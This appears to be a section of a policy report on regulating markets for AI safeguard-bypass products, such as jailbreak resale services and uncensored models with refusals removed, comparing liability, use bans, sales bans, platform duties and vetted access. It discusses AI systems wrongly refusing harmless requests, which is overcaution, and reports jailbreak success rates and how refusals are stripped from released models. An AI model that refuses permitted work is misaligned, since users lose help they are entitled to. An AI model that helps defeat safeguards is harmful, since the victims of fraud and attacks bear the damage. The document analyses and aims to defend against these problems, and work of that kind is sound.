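To act against a seller for deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that the seller made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their purchase. It does not have to prove that the seller bypassed a safeguard. In September 2024 the FTC used this law against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

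The same reasoning would cover a seller who passed off an ordinary language model as specialised hacking AI, or who took payment for WormGPT and delivered nothing. It doesn't apply to users. But the FTC relies heavily on complaints, and a customer who wanted help with fraud is unlikely to file one. Sellers are also often anonymous or abroad.

The FTC has tried to use consumer law against an AI tool that could deceive people other than its buyers. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature for producing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature could generate detailed reviews with no basis in the user's experience, and in December 2024 it barred the company from selling any review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners had objected that the agency was punishing a tool because some customers might misuse it. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order.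 A case against a jailbreak service on the same theory would face opposition within the agency. However, the case would be easier to make against a service advertised for crime than against a general writing assistant.

Consumer protection could also help the genuine sellers in the underground market by removing the fraudulent ones. That is a good reason for the FTC to make protecting underground buyers a low priority. This risk is less of a concern when a seller targets honest customers, such as small companies that want to test their own security. The law poses little risk to researchers who describe their tools accurately, and they benefit from it when they buy tools from others.

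## Options for governing the market

Existing laws apply mainly to sellers who steal access to a model, help make illegal images or lie to their customers. For governments that want to go further, no single option is likely to be enough. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached the same conclusion about AI risks in general. It identified ten gaps in British policy and suggested five overlapping approaches, including making it a crime to misuse a model for harm.

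### Punish only the harm

A government could leave bypass products unregulated and punish the crimes people commit with them. A fraud victim loses the same amount whether the scammer used a jailbreak, an uncensored model or no AI, and a law against fraud doesn't punish honest customers.

American senators proposed something similar in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into company and government computers. On September 29, Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also clarify that criminal hacking laws apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit a crime. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their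 models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the legislation.

Punishment comes too late for the gravest harms, and many offenders could never pay for the damage. Kriminal's claimed traffic would have brought in less than $2,000, which would not compensate one company for a ransomware attack. The senators argued that AI companies would do more to prevent misuse if they were liable for it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The argument is a good one when applied to companies with money to lose, but liability does not help with an anonymous seller.

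Prosecutors may also struggle to prove intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that this requirement, written with human offenders in mind, could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. He recommended strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for damage without proof of fault. Intent should be easier to prove against the customer of a jailbreak service, because someone who paid for an AI system that doesn't refuse will have trouble claiming they didn't expect it to help with a crime.

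Strict liability is harder to apply to an uncensored model because the original developer, the person who altered it and the company hosting it all contributed to the harm. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and said responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. That is the developer before release and usually the host afterwards, since the developer can no longer change the released copies. A law that made developers pay for any harm others caused with altered copies could end open release.

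### Punish use

A ban on using bypass products would apply to customers whose sellers are abroad or anonymous, and to people who download a model for free. But it works only if people expect to be caught. Drivers in Virginia mostly kept their radar detectors despite the state's ban, and some truckers treated fines under the federal ban as a business expense.

An uncensored model running on a home computer is much harder to detect than a radar detector. The hypothetical customer described earlier gained $31 a month from using a free uncensored model. If police caught one user in 10,000 each month, the fine would have to be $310,000 to offset that gain. Few legislatures would set a fine that high for asking a chatbot a question, and few judges would want to impose it.

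Hawley has proposed penalties on that scale for a different purpose. A bill he introduced in 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI. A person who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could have faced up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. The bill would have been a poor control on bypass products because it would have covered an unaltered DeepSeek model with its refusals intact, but not the uncensored versions of Western models, which outnumber those of Chinese models.

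A narrower offence could apply only to people who possess a bypass tool for use in a crime. Britain took a similar approach to electronic devices for stealing cars, with a defence for people who have a legitimate reason to own one. Police could then act on an uncensored model they found while investigating a planned fraud, without searching the computers of people they had no other reason to suspect. The offence would do little to reduce ordinary use, which causes little harm.

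### Ban sale and advertising

Sellers provide bypass products to people who could not defeat the safeguards themselves, so banning sales could help even if it did not stop determined criminals.

Earlier sales bans worked against companies that regulators could easily reach, such as the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, but not against foreign ones such as C.T.S. Technology, which never answered its $34.9 million penalty notice. A ban on AI bypass services would probably have the same weakness. It could remove a company like Abliteration from the American market, but would have little direct effect on an anonymous seller on a Russian forum.

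No bill in Congress appears to ban the sale of AI bypass tools as such. The main proposals instead put duties on AI developers. One is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House released in outline on November 19, 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from the leading developers. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

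The outline would let states adopt stronger protections, so a state could presumably ban jailbreak services. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would instead override state AI laws. If Congress took the Senate's approach without adding a federal ban on sales, it could prevent states from trying their own bans. State bans would be easy to evade, though. Virginians had to order radar detectors by mail or drive to another state, while customers of an online service wouldn't have to wait for delivery.

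### Three ways to word a ban

A sales ban has to define the forbidden product. Lawmakers could base the definition on what the product is for, what it does or how the seller describes it. Suppose that three otherwise identical laws forbid anyone to supply a product if:

- its maker designed it mainly to defeat an AI system's safeguards (purpose);
- one of its principal effects is to defeat those safeguards (effect);
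- the supplier advertises it as a way to avoid those safeguards (marketing).

All three laws would have to cover free supply as well as sales, or they would miss most uncensored models. The table applies the laws to four products. The security-testing tool is a program that tries known jailbreaks on a chatbot and reports which ones work, so the developer can block them.

| Product | Purpose | Effect | Marketing |
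|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller of jailbroken access | Covers it, if prosecutors can show that the seller built in a jailbreak | Covers it | Covers it until the seller changes the advertisement |
| Hosted uncensored model | Probably covers it, though the host can point to lawful uses | Covers it, and wrongly blocks supply to security testers and moderators | Covers it until the host changes its slogan |
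| Free download | Covers the person who removed the refusals, but perhaps not people who repackage the file | Covers both, and wrongly covers people who weakened the refusals by accident | Misses files with neutral names and wrongly covers some harmless ones |
| Security-testing tool | Wrongly covers it | Wrongly covers it | Wrongly covers it if the maker describes it honestly |

A ban based on a product's purpose requires evidence of what its maker intended. For Kriminal, that evidence could be the jailbreak instructions behind the service. Someone who repackages a model could truthfully say that he only compressed a file so that it would run on a laptop. Lawmakers could exempt the testing tool by limiting the ban to products meant to help people commit crimes, but that would also exempt a host that advertises to banks and researchers.

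A ban that defines products by their effect is the hardest to evade, since relabelling a product doesn't change what it does. It also catches the most people it wasn't aimed at. A hospital that retrained an open model to summarise medical notes could accidentally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, then break the law by sharing it.

A ban on marketing products as ways to defeat safety controls is the easiest to enforce, because investigators only have to read the advertisement. It is also the easiest to avoid. Sellers of laser jammers called them parking sensors, and a jailbreak seller could call his service a private assistant. The ban could also penalize Multiverse Computing for advertising two models as "uncensored", even though they were supposed to keep refusing harmful requests. It would not cover a dangerous model with an innocuous name.

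The best of these options is probably the effect wording with two additions. The first, borrowed from the Clean Air Act, would make suppliers liable only if they know, or have good reason to know, that customers will use the product to defeat the safeguards, which would protect the hospital. The second is a defence for suppliers who take reasonable steps to limit access to people with a lawful need. A host could then go on serving security testers if it checked its customers and kept enough records to investigate complaints, but not if it sold to anyone and kept no record of requests.

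This version would still need to define "reasonable steps", and checks that a large host can afford might be too expensive for a volunteer who shares testing software. A separate exemption for good-faith research could protect the volunteer. In the United States, a ban on publishing model files would probably also face a free-speech challenge.

### When earlier bans worked

Bans on bypass products have worked better where there were few sellers, officials could see the product in use, customers had no free substitute, and most people supported the underlying control. The table gives a rough judgment for each market.

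| Market | Few sellers | Visible use | No free substitute | Broad support for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detectors in cars | No | Partly, with a detector-detector | Mostly, until phone apps | No, under the 55 mph limit |
| Jammers | At home but not abroad | Yes, because they transmit | Yes | Yes |
| Emissions delete kits | Several large ones | Only on inspection | Mostly | Divided |
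| AI jailbreak services | No | Partly, to the AI company | No | Depends on the subject |
| Uncensored models | A few large distributors | No | No, since most are free | Depends on the subject |

None of the earlier bans met all four conditions, and there are too few cases to show which condition matters most. The jammer ban came closest, because investigators could trace a jammer by its signal and American retailers had little reason to defend the product. It fell short mainly on the first condition, because so many sellers were abroad.

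A ban can also lose political support after it passes, as the pardons for delete-kit sellers showed. A future government could be as lenient with people who sell uncensored models, particularly if the public comes to see AI refusals as a nuisance.

AI bypass products do badly on most of these conditions, so a broad ban is unlikely to work well. A narrow ban is more likely to work because support for safeguards varies widely by subject. Even Abliteration's models refuse to write child sexual abuse material. Hardly anyone would defend a tool made to produce that material or carry out ransomware attacks, but many people would defend a model that writes violent fiction.

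### Put duties on hosts, payment firms and search engines

Sellers depend on other companies to reach customers. Kriminal appeared in Google search, undressing apps advertised on Facebook, and three accounts produced more than half of the compressed uncensored models that 10a Labs counted. A legal duty on those companies could therefore affect many sellers at once, including foreign ones.

A rule could require a search engine to drop a jailbreak service from its results, or a payment company to close the seller's account, once a court or regulator had identified the service. The FCC's rules for marketplaces that list jammers and the Take It Down Act's deadline for removing nonconsensual intimate images already work in a similar way.

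Payment companies have the least power over the underground market because many of its sellers take cryptocurrency. They would have more power over businesses that operate openly and charge monthly subscriptions to a card. Search engines could make services harder to find for curious newcomers, but not for people who already belong to a criminal forum.

Hosts of open models may have trouble telling a dangerous file from a harmless one, and a company that risks a penalty for leaving a file up will tend to remove too much. Hugging Face has been inconsistent even with models openly advertised for cyberattacks.

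Hosts could judge a model by its behaviour instead of its description. The standard refusal tests that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3 clearly distinguished the original from the altered copy. A host could run such tests on any model that exceeded a certain number of downloads and was capable enough to cause serious harm. It could ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model that failed, rather than delete every such model, so that researchers could still use it.

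If a model were removed from the main site, determined users would still find copies on other sites or get them from friends. But the model would be less convenient to get, and demand for uncensored models seems to depend heavily on convenience. Regulators should also give people a way to appeal, since a small developer could lose most of their audience if a model were removed by mistake.

### Require safeguards that survive release

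Hosts can limit access to an altered model only after someone has made it. They would have far less to police if developers could release models whose refusals were very hard to remove. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among its ten gaps and called for stronger safeguards. It argued that open-weight models spread easily, are hard to control once public, and could become embedded across the British economy.

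American proposals would also cover open releases. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Hawley introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Its definition of "deploy", reproduced on Congress.wiki, includes releasing an open-source system. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, the tests would have to match or exceed real-world jailbreaking techniques, and a developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill at the hearing in September 2026.

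The FCC could act quickly against radar detectors that interfered with satellite dishes because engineers knew how to build detectors that leaked less radio energy. Nobody yet knows how to build an open-weight model whose refusals reliably survive retraining, so a law requiring this today would in practice ban the open release of capable models.

Two proposals try to avoid an all-or-nothing rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, recommends tiers of release, with a rigorous risk assessment to decide how open each model can be. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls for stronger safeguards, clear thresholds for open release and societies better able to withstand misuse. It warns that a single serious misuse could turn the public against openness, which gives supporters of open models a reason to accept some limits.

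A practical rule could require developers to test models on the assumption that somebody will remove their refusals. Before releasing a model, the developer would remove the refusals from a private copy and test what that copy could help a malicious user do. The developer could publish the model if the copy added little to what people could already do with other tools, but would have to delay or limit the release if it added a lot. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in much this way, so the method is feasible, though regulators would need their own testers to check a company's results.

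The British rule would not bind developers in other countries, and the committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. Even a joint British and American rule would leave Chinese developers free to publish. An unrestricted foreign model might soon replace one that regulators had held back. The delay would still give defenders some time to repair their systems, but a longer delay would require an international agreement. The committee is collecting evidence on a possible global convention in 2027.

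### Give vetted users lawful access

Some of the best customers for an uncensored model have legitimate reasons to want one. Security testers have less need of Abliteration if they can get unrestricted help from a leading AI company, and a sales ban is easier to defend if honest professionals have that alternative.

Withholding access can also leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* describes an attack in which the victim had weaker AI tools than the attacker, whose operator had switched the restrictions off. Its conclusion that safeguards of this kind "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else" is overstated, since criminals on the forums complained that jailbreaks had become scarce and short-lived. But the commentary is right that defenders need tools at least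 as good as their attackers'.

The rules that let trained police jam drones offer a model, though it is too early to know whether they prevent abuse. AI developers already run similar but smaller programmes, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.

Each approved customer is also a new target for thieves. If 1,000 organisations had unrestricted access and each had a 1% chance of having its login details stolen in a year, about ten would have them stolen that year. As the Jet Night case showed, a thief can make a huge number of requests before anyone notices. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting how fast each account can send requests and by removing only the safeguards that interfere with a customer's work.

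Private vetting tends to favour large organisations that a developer already knows. An independent body could accredit smaller firms and individual researchers, and require participating companies to accept its decisions or explain a refusal. This would also make it harder for a company to shut out its critics.

Some researchers need legal protection more than a special version of the model. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for research on generative AI as part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, along with government rewards for people who find safety flaws. Besides protecting researchers from lawsuits, the law would have to limit a company's power to ban someone for good-faith testing, because most of the evidence that researchers gave the Copyright Office concerned account bans. In return, the law could require researchers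 to report what they found and give the company time to fix it before publishing.

### Reduce wrongful refusals

Many people who look for a way around an AI system's refusal had asked for something harmless. If AI systems stopped refusing harmless requests, these people would have no need to buy a bypass, and no one would have to police them.

Fewer refusals would probably hurt sellers first and reduce the use of free models more slowly. In the earlier invented example, a lower refusal rate made the paid service no longer worth its price, while the free model was still worth using.

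Loosening a restriction may not end the market for defeating it. Radar detectors remained on sale after Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995, and some people still wanted to drive faster than the new limits allowed. Similarly, some people will always want help that an AI system should refuse.

The danger is that a developer will reduce wrongful refusals by simply blocking less. Developers can avoid this by using better information to decide what to block, such as a second check on suspicious requests or proof that the user is a security professional. Regulators could ask developers to publish how often their systems refuse a standard set of harmless requests. The regulators could keep part of the set secret so that nobody could train a model to pass the test.

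Governments can also make the problem worse. After the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, the White House demanded that Anthropic block all jailbreaks, according to Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*. Security researchers called that impossible, and the available figures support them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If every set of ten attempts had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.

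A company ordered to stop every jailbreak will block more and more harmless requests, as Anthropic did when it trained a filter to stop Amazon's technique. A better standard would measure both how long skilled testers need to break the safeguards and how many harmless requests the system refuses. A developer that improved its security score by driving honest users to the bypass market would then do worse on the second measure.
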